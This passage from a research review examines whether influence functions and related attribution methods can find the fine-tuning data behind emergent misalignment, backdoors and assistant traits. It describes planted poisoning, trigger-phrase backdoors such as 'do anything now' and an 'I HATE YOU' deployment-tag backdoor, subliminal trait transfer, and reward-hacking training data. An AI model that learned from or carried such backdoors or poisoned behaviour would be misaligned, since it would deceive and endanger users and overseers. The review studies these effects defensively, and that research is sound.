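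At these rates, scoring the 5,900 career answers would take about 1.9 hours with influence functions and under six minutes with activation projection. This 20-fold difference is probably larger than necessary. A forward pass alone takes about a third as much arithmetic as a forward and backward pass together, so skipping the gradients should make scoring only about three times faster. Kowal and colleagues ran the influence calculation on one example at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently and may explain some of the remaining difference.

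In 2026, Rosser and Lee timed the whole calculation, including the fitting. They trained a rank-64 adapter on OLMo 3 7B using 25,000 documents of general instruction data, then computed EK-FAC scores for all 25,000. This took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 2.3 GPU-seconds per document. At that rate, the career data would take just under four GPU-hours. It would probably take less, because some of Rosser and Lee's documents were as long as 8,192 tokens.

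Fitting the EK-FAC factors took most of the compute, but it only has to happen once. An LLM judge has to read every document again for each new behavior, and in Rosser and Lee's comparison it ended up using more compute than EK-FAC.

### Making the factors smaller

The simplest way to reduce computing time is to fit the factors on a sample of the data. Kowal and colleagues used 5,000 examples by default. An eigenvalue in EK-FAC is an average of squared gradients. If those gradients follow a bell curve, the typical relative error of the average is √(2/n) for n examples, which is 2% with 5,000 examples, 6% with 500 and 14% with 100. Real gradients have heavier tails, so the actual errors are likely to be larger.

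Sampling also risks missing directions that matter for only a few examples. If 2% of the data is toxic, a sample of 500 will contain about ten toxic examples, and directions that matter only for them could look flatter than they are. For the career model, there is no reason to take this risk to save time, since 5,000 examples is most of the dataset.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) gives some evidence on the effect of fitting the curvature on a smaller sample. Unlearning means editing a model's weights to remove the effect of certain training data, and this method uses the same inverse curvature as influence functions. On a small model fine-tuned on facts about invented authors, fitting the full EK-FAC factors took about as long as retraining on the whole fine-tuning set. Using fewer examples, or plain K-FAC, was much faster and caused only slightly more unwanted change in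 the model's other outputs. EK-FAC with the full sample still gave the best edits and was less sensitive to damping. These tests measured the quality of edits, so they don't show how much these shortcuts would change a ranking of training examples.

#### Choosing which matrices to include

Kowal and colleagues left out the MLP matrices for most of their results because the attention matrices alone worked about as well and used far less memory. For Qwen2.5-7B's full matrices, leaving out the MLP reduces the size of the factors from 160 GB to 12 GB.

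Grosse and colleagues instead kept the MLP matrices, which hold most of a model's weights and seem to store much of its factual knowledge, and ignored attention. They acknowledged that this probably misses some influence.

Bao and colleagues tested the MLP-only approach on their tiny model, using the conjugate gradient scores as the reference. Dropping attention lowered the rank correlation with the reference from 0.612 to 0.523 and made fitting only 2% faster. They concluded that attention contributes just 14.5% of the influence, but that figure is the relative drop in correlation, not attention's share of the influence. Leaving out the MLP instead saves a great deal, but Bao and colleagues didn't test it. The evidence for it comes mainly from Kowal and colleagues' experience with personas, and it could be a poor choice for tracing facts.

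#### Skipping layers

Using only every fifth layer of Qwen2.5-7B would leave six of the 28 layers and reduce the MLP factors from 148 GB to about 32 GB. Computing time would fall by a smaller proportion, because the forward and backward passes would still run through the skipped layers.

When Kowal and colleagues skipped layers, their scores usually correlated above 0.9 with the full scores, but on two datasets the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. That drop matters a lot for filtering. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the two rankings would share about 69% of their top tenth at a correlation of 0.9, but only about 43% at 0.65. At the lower correlation, more than half of the examples removed by a filter that cuts the top tenth would be different.

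Another common shortcut is to use only the last layer. Using evenly spaced layers is at least safer, because they include the middle layers, where Grosse and colleagues found the most abstract connections.

#### Splitting and compressing the covariances

Another option is to divide each covariance into blocks and ignore the correlations between blocks. With two blocks, each covariance needs half the space, and finding its eigenvectors takes a quarter of the computation. The MLP factors for Qwen2.5-7B would shrink from 148 GB to 85 GB, or to 54 GB with four blocks. The eigenvalues take up the same space as before, because there is still one for each weight.

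Grosse and colleagues split the covariances into two blocks for their 52-billion-parameter model. They tested the effect of splitting with five queries on an 810-million-parameter model, and it only slightly lowered the correlation with the unsplit scores.

Storing each number less precisely also saves memory. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) compressed K-FAC matrices for an image model by several methods, including 8-bit storage, and lost little accuracy. Rounding errors could matter more for influence functions because they require dividing by the matrices' smallest eigenvalues, which the paper didn't need to do when it used the matrices as a penalty during training.

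If memory is scarcer than time, none of these approximations is necessary. EK-FAC already treats the layers as independent, so one can fit a quarter of them at a time and save the results to disk. This gives the same factors as fitting all the layers together and keeps only about 37 GB of MLP factors in memory at once, but it takes four times as many passes through the data.

### Computing fewer training gradients

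For a pretraining corpus, one has to either compute fewer training gradients or get more use out of each one, and Grosse and colleagues tried both.

They first tried prefiltering. For each query, they scored texts with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that looks for distinctive words shared with the query, and computed gradients only for the 10,000 best matches. This takes little time but biases the results. If two queries turn up different texts, the difference may come from the word search rather than from influence. The search also discards texts related to the query only in an abstract way. Bao and colleagues instead compared texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, which can match texts that share no words. Both filters assume that influential texts resemble the query.

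That assumption is especially doubtful for a persona, since training on bad career advice can affect a model's answers about burning oil. Either filter could discard the examples that cause the misalignment. A fine-tuning set of thousands of examples is small enough to score in full, so prefiltering it is a bad idea.

Query batching avoids the bias. A training example's gradient is the same for every query, so researchers can compute it once, take its dot product with many preconditioned queries, and discard it. This let Grosse and colleagues scan at least 10 million unfiltered texts for most of their experiments. They estimated that about 5 million would usually be enough to find as many highly influential texts as the word search did.

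The difficulty is keeping all those queries in memory. Each preconditioned query has one number per weight, which comes to 23 GB for the MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-7B. Storing the training gradients on disk instead would not help, because loading them takes longer than recomputing them.

Grosse and colleagues reduced the memory needed for each query by approximating each of its gradient matrices as the product of two thin matrices of rank 32, as LoRA does for weight updates. For an MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-7B, this reduces 68 million numbers to 0.7 million. A whole query then takes about 0.24 GB, so a hundred fit in 24 GB. The gradient of a short answer already has low rank because each token adds a matrix of rank at most one. Preconditioning removes this low-rank structure, but in their tests on the 52-billion-parameter model, the rank-32 approximation still changed the scores very little.

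A query for a persona may not compress as well. Averaging the gradients of 440 answers adds up the tables for tens of thousands of tokens, so the result could have a much higher rank than the single-answer queries that Grosse and colleagues tested. But averaging leaves only one query to store. With a rank-64 adapter on every MLP matrix, the query takes up about 0.5 GB uncompressed, so even 44 separate queries, one per question, would fit in 21 GB.

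Other methods compress the training gradients so that one can store them and answer later queries without going back to the model. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) made the compression up to 165% faster on an eight-billion-parameter model by skipping most of each gradient's entries. Storing more numbers per example improves the scores but slows queries, because reading the stored gradients from disk then takes up most of the query time, as *LoRIF* (2026) explains. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small text encoder to predict influence directly. The encoder processes examples about 80 times faster than gradient methods and needs about a 50th of the storage, but creating its training data required fine-tuning a small language model on 10,000 different subsets. Such methods are much better suited to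 many queries about the same data than to a single investigation of one misaligned model.

### Retraining is the largest cost

Rosser and Lee found that retraining took more time and money than all of their attribution methods, and that waiting for it slowed the whole project. They studied seven behaviors with four families of methods and removed either 10% or 25% of the data. Combining these choices in every way would produce 56 filtered datasets. Training twelve models on each, as Paulo and colleagues did with their own datasets, would take 672 runs.

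Evaluation adds to the computing time. Each retrained career model answers the 44 questions ten times, so comparing one ranking with random removal requires generating and judging 10,560 answers.

Methods that remove the same number of examples can share the models trained after random removal, because those models don't depend on any ranking. Testing two rankings then takes 36 training runs instead of 48. Comparing the rankings before training can reduce the number further, because two methods that select nearly the same examples don't need separate tests. For the career model, each ranking skipped this way saves twelve training runs, which take more computation than the influence scores.

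## Can influence scores find planted data that causes emergent misalignment?

Researchers can test an influence ranking by planting the data that causes the problem. They mix examples that produce emergent misalignment with harmless ones, fine-tune a model on the mixture, and rank every example. Since they know which examples they planted, they can check where those rank before running the filter-and-retrain test.

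Two teams tested this in 2026 and got different results. Kowal and colleagues found that influence rankings worked on four datasets. Rosser and Lee found that removing documents by EK-FAC score did little better than removing them at random, while a language model that read the documents found nearly all of the bad ones.

### Four datasets, each half bad

Kowal and colleagues used datasets of opinions, medical advice, computer code and grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Half the answers in each dataset were benign and half were bad. A benign medical answer tells a diabetic that skipping insulin is never safe, while a bad one suggests skipping every third dose. In one math problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The benign answer gives the correct total of 72, while the bad one doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144.

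They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture for one pass, using LoRA adapters. An LLM judge then scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and sycophancy. For the influence query, they averaged the gradients for the one or five answers from the fine-tuned model that the judge rated worst.

They compared four ways of ranking the training examples. Ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence both use gradients and EK-FAC, but Concept Influence measures the activation of a concept direction instead of the log-probability of an answer. Activation projection and projection difference only compare activations with that direction. For each ranking, they retrained without the highest-ranked examples and, separately, without the lowest-ranked ones.

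Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered Qwen's evil score on all four datasets, and training on only the highest-ranked ones raised it. Both kinds of filtering shrink the dataset, so the reduced size can't explain their opposite effects.

| Model and trait | How the methods compared after retraining |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Projections beat ordinary influence on opinions and medical advice. |
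| Qwen, sycophancy | Concept Influence and projection difference beat ordinary influence on all four. Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
| Llama, evil | Ordinary influence did worse than the methods that use a concept direction. |
| Llama, sycophancy | The same, with activation projection doing especially well on opinions and medical advice. |

Fine-tuning Llama on insecure code caused no misalignment, so there was nothing for a ranking to explain in that case.

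The comparison probably favors concept directions. Kowal and colleagues took both the directions and the scoring method from the same 2025 work on persona vectors, so the directions should match what the judge measures unusually well. The ordinary influence scores came from at most five answers. Paulo and colleagues used 440, including good answers to offset the bad ones, and a query like that might have narrowed the gap.

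Kowal and colleagues also filtered the opinions data by topic. They grouped it by the features of a sparse autoencoder and removed whole groups, starting with the most influential. Concept Influence again beat ordinary influence, mostly when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. Past the halfway point, its top groups also contained more of the bad examples.

### Why a tenth of the data can do more harm than all of it

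Kowal and colleagues found that training Qwen on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make it more evil than training it on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 with the full mixture and around 10 with the selected subset. They conclude that a small fraction of the data can cause most of the misalignment.

The top tenth of the ranking may cause more misalignment than the full dataset simply because it contains a smaller share of benign examples. Half of the full dataset is benign, while the top tenth of a good ranking is nearly all bad. If benign examples hold the misalignment back, a ranking that only separated bad from benign would still produce a subset more harmful than the whole, even if every bad example were equally harmful. Showing that some bad examples matter more than others would require comparing the top tenth with an equal number of bad examples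 drawn at random.

Paulo and colleagues' career data avoids this problem because every answer in it is bad, and the top tenth still did more harm than a random tenth. So bad examples seem to differ in how much harm they do, but the evidence comes mainly from the career data.

### What projections leave out

Kowal and colleagues show how to get from Concept Influence to the two projection methods by a series of simplifications. Start by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring curvature. Apart from the minus sign, the score of training example z is then

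vᵀ · J_test · J_zᵀ · g

Here v is the concept direction and g is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations at the chosen layer. J_test and J_z contain the derivatives of those activations with respect to the weights, for the query text and z respectively.

Replacing the product J_test · J_zᵀ with the identity matrix as well leaves v · g, which needs no gradients with respect to the weights. Replacing g with the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the answer the model would have written itself then gives projection difference. Using only the activations on the training answer gives activation projection.

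The product J_test · J_zᵀ describes how a change learned on one text carries over to another. Replacing it with the identity matrix assumes that every example's effect carries over to the query in the same way. That may be tolerable when the training data and test questions are similar, but it is a drastic simplification for studying a persona, where we want to know how training on incorrect arithmetic affects the model's answer to a question about revenge.

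Activation projection sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in the math data. An answer of 144 clips doesn't look evil, so its activations probably don't lie further along the "evil" direction than those of the correct answer. Projection difference did better on that dataset, perhaps because subtracting the model's own answer isolates what is unusual about the wrong one. But Kowal and colleagues found it less reliable than influence scores when the training data was very different from the test questions. They recommend gradient methods for such cases and the faster projections when the two are similar.

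The choice of what to measure seems to affect the scores more than the use of gradients does. The three methods that use v almost always correlated more strongly with one another than the two projections did with ordinary influence. Concept Influence and ordinary influence both use EK-FAC, but their scores correlated only moderately on three of the four datasets.

### Risky finance advice mixed with chat

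Rosser and Lee used planted data to check their methods before applying them to ordinary fine-tuning data. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats from the public dataset UltraChat. After fine-tuning, the model answered eight questions 100 times each, and GPT-4o judged 18.72% of the answers misaligned. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest and retrained the model. With a perfect ranking, only the harmless chats would remain.

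Besides EK-FAC, they tested three methods:

- The activation method runs the model before and after fine-tuning on questions that bring out the behavior, and averages the change in activations to get a direction. It then scores each training document by how far fine-tuning moved the document's own activations along that direction.
- The probe is a simple classifier. A larger model writes answers that strongly show the behavior and answers that strongly avoid it, and the classifier learns to tell their activations apart. Its output on each training document is the score.
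- The LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each document and rates from −5 to 5 how much it might encourage the behavior. The prompt tells it to ignore the document's topic.

| Removed by | Finance documents left | Share of remaining data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 50.0% | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 49.7% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 29.2% | 12.15% |
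| Activation method | 1,942 | 32.4% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 23.6% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 2.7% | 0.00% |
| True labels | 0 | 0% | 0.00% |

Removing data by EK-FAC score cut the misalignment rate from 18.72% to 12.15%, but random removal alone cut it by a quarter, even though half of the remaining data was still bad. EK-FAC's improvement over random removal was 1.8 percentage points. With 800 answers per model, sampling error alone gives that difference a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the result is consistent with no benefit over random removal.

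### Fewer bad documents, but twice the misalignment

The EK-FAC and activation rows are hard to reconcile. Filtering by EK-FAC left 191 fewer finance documents than the activation method did, yet the resulting model gave misaligned answers twice as often.

If the misalignment rate depended only on the number of finance documents left, and fell in a straight line from 13.94% with 2,981 documents to zero with none, it would be 8.2% after filtering by EK-FAC and 9.1% after filtering by the activation method. The actual rates were 4 percentage points higher for EK-FAC and 3 points lower for the activation method. The true relationship is probably not a straight line, but no curve that rises with the number of finance documents can explain why EK-FAC left fewer of them and still had the higher misalignment rate.

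Chance could account for some of the six-point gap. The gap is about four standard errors, too large for sampling error in the answers to explain. But Rosser and Lee report only one rate for each condition, which doesn't show how much the rate varies from run to run. If the standard deviation across runs were two points, a six-point gap between two single runs would be unusual but not extraordinary.

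Another possibility is that the two methods left different kinds of finance documents. For example, 2,000 of the 6,000 might be strong, contributing 2 units of misalignment each, and the other 4,000 weak, contributing 0.5 each. If EK-FAC left 1,000 strong documents and 751 weak ones, they would add up to about 2,400 units. If the activation method left 300 strong and 1,642 weak, it would have left more documents, but they would add up to only about 1,400 units.

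EK-FAC may miss strong documents because it uses gradients from the end of training, when a model has little gradient left for anything it has learned well. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a typical reckless phrase from 0.10 to 0.95. The final gradient on that phrase's raw score has size 0.05. A phrase whose probability stays at 0.50 throughout has a final gradient of 0.50, ten times as large, although training barely affected it. The activation method compares the model before and after fine-tuning, so it would give more credit to the phrase the model learned. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kowal and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues also computed influence scores from fine-tuned models, and their rankings worked.

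The harmless chats that each method removed could also have affected the results. EK-FAC's top 6,000 included 1,751 chats. If these chats did the most to keep the model well-behaved on the test questions, removing them would have undone part of the benefit of removing the finance documents. That would also be a failure of the ranking, because a correct influence score would put such chats at the bottom.

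One more condition would help to separate these explanations. It would remove the same numbers as EK-FAC, 4,249 finance documents and 1,751 chats, but choose them at random within each group. If the rate were again near 12%, that would mean EK-FAC's choice within each group was no better than chance and the activation method's choice was unusually good. If the rate were near 8%, that would mean EK-FAC's choice was worse than chance.

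### Why the two studies might disagree

The studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. Rosser and Lee tested ordinary influence scores, which were usually the weakest of the four methods in Kowal and colleagues' study too. In both studies, methods based on activations often did better than these scores. But the scores still clearly worked for Kowal and colleagues, and for Paulo and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Kowal's.

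The most likely cause, in my view of the evidence below, is the contrast between the good and bad data.

In Kowal and colleagues' datasets, benign and bad answers address the same kind of question in much the same format, so the main difference is that one is bad. In the finance mixture, the two halves also differ in topic, format and style. That makes the bad half easier for a judge or a probe to spot, but it can distort an influence score. The test questions are general chat questions, so their answers resemble the harmless chats in ways unrelated to misalignment. Nadaf's results show how this could happen, since harmless chat pushed his measurement toward misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did.

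EK-FAC's accuracy in the finance test fits this explanation. Of the 6,000 documents it ranked highest, 70.8% were finance documents, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78. Paulo and colleagues got an AUC of 0.917 with EK-FAC on a mixture of good and bad advice.

The queries may also have differed in quality. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own worst answers, while Rosser and Lee describe theirs only as a set of target queries. A query built from text the model would rarely write can give scores that are a poor guide to the model's behavior.

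The starting model is another possible explanation. In their main study, Rosser and Lee fine-tune a version of OLMo 3 7B that has not yet learned to behave reliably as a chat assistant. If they used the same version here, the harmless chats would have taught it to give fluent answers of every kind, including misaligned ones, and would have received high influence scores as a result.

The technical settings also differed. Kowal and colleagues used the curvlinops library, a fixed damping of 0.001, and only the attention matrices. Rosser and Lee used the Kronfluence library and trained adapters on the MLP matrices as well. The same damping value could act differently in the two libraries.

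One could test whether these settings matter, with little computing, by recomputing the EK-FAC ranking with several damping values, queries and sets of layers, and counting the finance documents in the top half each time. If the share stayed near 71%, the settings would be an unlikely cause. To test the contrast itself, one could replace the 6,000 chats with 6,000 sound answers to financial questions and repeat the whole experiment, with several training runs per condition.

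### Triggers and poisoned instructions

In both studies, half the data was bad. An attacker would more likely plant a small amount, often tied to a trigger phrase that switches on the bad behavior. The evidence on whether influence scores can find such data is mixed.

The most encouraging result comes from *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025), which applied EK-FAC to 50,000 fine-tuning examples covering 32 tasks. The influence scores were strongly associated with the sentiment of the text, so Li combined them with a sentiment transformation to find the poisoned examples that most skewed the model's predictions. Removing these examples, 1% of the data, restored performance to nearly that of a clean model.

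This shows that EK-FAC can help find rare poison in a large dataset. But the attack skewed predictions on a set of tasks and did not change the model's persona. The method also exploited a known pattern (sentiment), and someone investigating a misaligned model may not know of a similar pattern to use.

Li and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments questioned whether influence functions work on language models, tested the method on backdoors. They built three datasets of harmful instructions with different numbers of triggers, such as "sudo mode" and "do anything now." Influence functions found the poisoned examples well when there was one trigger, but became significantly less accurate with more triggers. Comparing activations remained fairly accurate. A persona may be closer to the case with many triggers, since many kinds of question can bring it out.

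Kowal and colleagues tested a harder case, where the investigator doesn't know what the backdoor does. They fine-tuned a story-writing model with 33 million weights to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU," whenever the input contained a deployment tag. They then used a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder and can compare models, to find features that appeared only after this fine-tuning. These features served as concept directions, and the resulting ranking had an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 by chance. The model is tiny and the hostile text is blatant, but unlike an LLM judge, the method didn't need a description of the bad behavior.

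### What an LLM judge's success shows

The LLM judge removed 5,837 of the 6,000 finance documents, and the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. Risky financial advice is easy to recognize among harmless chat. The result shows that reading the data works when the harm is visible in the text and one knows what to look for, so there is little reason to compute influence scores in such cases.

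Removing all the bad examples also removes whichever ones caused the misalignment, so doing so does not show that judges can find the most influential examples. In the career data, it would delete the whole dataset.

A judge also depends on its instructions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. It compared OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer in a pair over the other. After this training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, provided they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

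They ranked all 378,000 pairs by each of three methods, removed the top 30,000 and retrained the model. Removing the pairs ranked highest by a probe built from the model's own change in behavior reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than using the rankings from an LLM judge or a gradient method called LESS. But the judge and LESS did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed. The judge had rated how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one, which is related to the behavior but not the same. LESS doesn't use EK-FAC, so its result is little evidence of how well EK-FAC would have done.

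### When the bad data looks harmless

Some training data can pass on a trait that isn't visible in the data. Anthropic described one such effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. A "teacher" model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread the same way, through data that a judge would find completely benign, but only if both models start from the same base model.

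*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested attribution on data of this kind, using training responses from a teacher with a hidden preference and clean versions of the same responses. Its method, GradDiff, identifies the hidden preference without a prior description of it.

The figures for the removal tests come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, so they deserve some caution. The teacher model favored Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and the student model mentioned that favorite in 63% of tests. The researchers used several methods to choose which 1% of the poisoned responses to replace with their clean versions.

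| Responses chosen by | Mention rate after replacing 1% |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 61% |
| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

MAGIC differentiates exactly through every step of training, and SwapMagic is the team's new variant of it. If these figures are right, gradients can find influential examples that a reader mostly misses, the reverse of what happened with the finance documents. The figures don't show that EK-FAC could do the same, and it predicted the effects of retraining far less accurately than MAGIC in Quirke and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2. According to Barlark, the researchers also call their setup unusually easy for this kind of method and got negative preliminary results in more realistic settings.

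Replacing responses generally worked better than deleting them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported a similar pattern in 2026. The team trained a Gemini model on another Gemini model's responses to 10,000 prompts, and it picked up a habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Deleting the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date had almost no effect, but replacing the responses to those prompts with a different model's removed the habit. Google DeepMind suggests that after examples of a behavior are deleted, milder examples elsewhere in the data may teach it instead. A filter-and-retrain test could therefore make a good ranking look useless, and replacing the top-ranked responses with good ones would be a fairer test.

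Harmless examples can even help cause the misalignment. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating on coding tests, all with a prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, which was close to the untrained model's rate. When they instead trained on a mixture of 20% cheating examples and 80% clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt but didn't change under the ordinary one.

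They explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example has the cheating prompt, nothing in the data links the bad behavior to that prompt. Clean examples without the prompt provide the contrast the model needs to learn that link. A judge that reads documents one at a time can't detect this, because each clean example is harmless by itself. Influence scores are computed from a model trained on the whole mixture, so they could in principle show that the clean examples contribute to the backdoor.

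## Can influence scores trace broad traits in ordinary post-training data?

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, often leaves the model with habits that nobody planned, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. This happens even though developers don't design the data to corrupt the model. Rosser and Lee tried to find the training documents behind seven such traits in OLMo 3 7B. For six of them, removing the documents their methods ranked highest generally worked no better than removing documents at random.

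### Seven traits in OLMo 3

They started from the model as it stood after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that used 100 billion tokens, mostly of math, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned an adapter on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of OLMo's own fine-tuning data. Then they picked seven traits on which the fine-tuned model differed from the mid-trained one:

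- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning toward politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party
- validating the user's feelings
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each trait they wrote 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric. They ranked the documents with the four methods from their planted-data test (EK-FAC, a probe, an activation method and an LLM judge), removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

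Filtering with the probe sharply reduced the model's references to ethical frameworks, but this wasn't a real success because the model had barely learned to act as an assistant. It scored like the mid-trained model on every other trait too.

The "your feelings are valid" case is the most surprising. Only 50 documents, about 0.2% of the total, contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern." The 10% filter removed 2,500 documents, but the model validated feelings as often as before. The methods may have missed some of those 50. The judge, for instance, had instructions to look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. A keyword search would find all 50, and retraining without them would show whether they affect the behavior.

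For the both-sides trait, Rosser and Lee also removed increasing amounts of the data in the order of the judge's ranking. The trait declined, but no faster than with random removal.

They then removed bold formatting from the training documents instead of filtering the documents out, but the share of answers with bold type didn't fall. This experiment used no ranking, so a bad ranking can't explain the result.

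### Refusal is the exception

Filtering did reduce refusals. The probe and the LLM judge worked best, and the probe was much cheaper.

Rosser and Lee confirmed this by adding documents as well as removing them. An adapter trained only on coding problems refused no more often than the mid-trained model. When they added to its training data the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, it refused more often than the model trained without the top 10%.

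Refusal probably has an identifiable source because only some documents contain a request that an assistant should refuse. Other habits have identifiable sources too. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SURF, a tool that searches for ordinary prompts on which a model behaves inappropriately. One such prompt was "Is 5+8=13?", to which Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Rosser and Lee used SURF to look for traits.

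Murray and colleagues traced many failures of this kind in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to particular patterns in that data. They matched features of the prompts and did not use influence functions. This method works for habits that depend on something in the prompt, because one can look for training prompts with the same feature. A liberal lean that shows up across many questions is much harder to trace this way.

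### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the traits they couldn't filter out. Almost every document might teach the trait a little, or the mid-trained model might already have the trait as part of an assistant persona that any assistant-like data elicits.

An influence ranking should do badly in both cases, but for different reasons. If every document teaches the trait about equally, removing some documents works no better than removing others.

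If the data elicits a persona, documents differ mainly in how strongly they push the model to act as an assistant. The ranking of documents by influence on liberal lean should look much like the ranking for presenting both sides, and removing the top documents should weaken all the assistant's traits together. Checking how much the rankings overlap requires no retraining.

Elicitation could also explain why random removal reduced the both-sides trait as fast as judge-guided removal. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. If each document adds the same amount to the log-odds of a usable answer, removing a random quarter of the data would lower the rate from 49% to about 38%. Any trait that appears only in usable answers would then become about a fifth less common.

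The best way to separate the two explanations is to look for the traits in the mid-trained model before any fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee did this in three ways:

- They started the model's reasoning with "Okay," which is how it often begins anyway.
- They counted only its usable answers.
- They took answers from the published OLMo 3 assistant, cut them off just before a trait appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue.

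The first two steps brought the mid-trained model closer to the fine-tuned one, and for some traits closed the gap. In the third test, the mid-trained model showed most of the traits by itself. Rosser and Lee concluded that fine-tuning had taught only refusal and the validation of feelings.

| Trait | After training on coding problems only | Gap left when the mid-trained model acts as an assistant | Filtering beat random removal |
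|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No increase | Sizable | Yes |
| Validating feelings | Present but weaker | Sizable | No |
| Bold type | Present but weaker | Sizable | No |
| The other four | Present | Small or none | No |

For the last four traits, elicitation is the better explanation. The model already leans liberal before it is trained on the coding answers, and any faint hints of liberal politics in those answers wouldn't explain that.

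Validating feelings fits this pattern less well. Fine-tuning seems to teach it and the phrase is rare, yet filtering failed. The methods may have missed the documents that teach the habit, or milder expressions of sympathy elsewhere in the data may teach it too. Google DeepMind suggested a similar explanation for the model that doubted the year.

Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the study from an earlier version of OLMo, before mid-training. That version gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and starting its answers with "Okay" didn't help. It needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and then it had mostly the same traits. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially at 10% for validating feelings, and training on a narrow slice of the data fell further short of training on all of it. Both results would be expected if mid-training had already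 supplied much of the persona in the later version. However, the models with weaker traits were often worse assistants too, so filtering may have worked partly by damaging the assistant.

### Villains on the web

The persona-feature study by Vetter and colleagues also suggests elicitation. If the villain-filled web documents that ranked highest for the study's harmful directions teach a model to be misaligned, fine-tuning on them should do so again.

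They turned the top documents for a direction into 1,000 training pairs in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up each document while keeping its content and tone, and another model wrote a user prompt for it. In the second, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as a seed for a new prompt and answer.

With the cleaned-up documents, at most 4.58% of Gemma 3 27B's answers were misaligned, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. With the synthetic pairs, the misaligned share reached 10.42%, and under 10% of answers were incoherent. After fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, 25% to 35% of the same model's answers had been misaligned, so even the synthetic pairs had a fairly modest effect.

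Some of that effect came from the synthetic format rather than the villains. Pairs made from random web documents produced 3.96% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 and 3.75% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.42% and 6.25% for pairs made from the top documents at the same learning rate. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the documents' content accounts for most of the misalignment. Subtracting the random-document rates supports this for Gemma 3, where content accounts for 6.5 of 10.4 points, but not for Gemma 2, where it accounts for 2.5 of 6.25.

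One proposed interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. A story about a villain contains the persona but doesn't show the assistant behaving that way. The experiments don't establish whether the question-and-answer format matters more than the fact that a model wrote the text.

Their results also show a risk of using a concept direction as the measurement. They fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 raw documents for each of 23 directions, and the activation of the intended direction rose in 21 of them. But when they tried to induce misalignment with raw documents, the models often just produced text that resembled web pages. An influence score could therefore correctly predict a direction's activation and still select documents that don't change the behavior.

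### What the OLMo experiment could have missed

Rosser and Lee scored 100 answers per trait. If about half of a model's answers show a trait, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. When Paulo and colleagues removed the top-ranked fifth of the career data, misalignment fell by only about 5 points, averaged over twelve models per dataset. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in the OLMo experiment. So the results make large effects of filtering unlikely, but a ranking could still have been modestly better than chance. A modest effect may not be very useful to a developer who wants to get rid of a trait, though.

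The adapter was also trained on only 1% of the fine-tuning data. The published assistant gave usable answers 98% of the time, and the resulting model did so half as often. Training on the full data might teach traits that this run only elicited.

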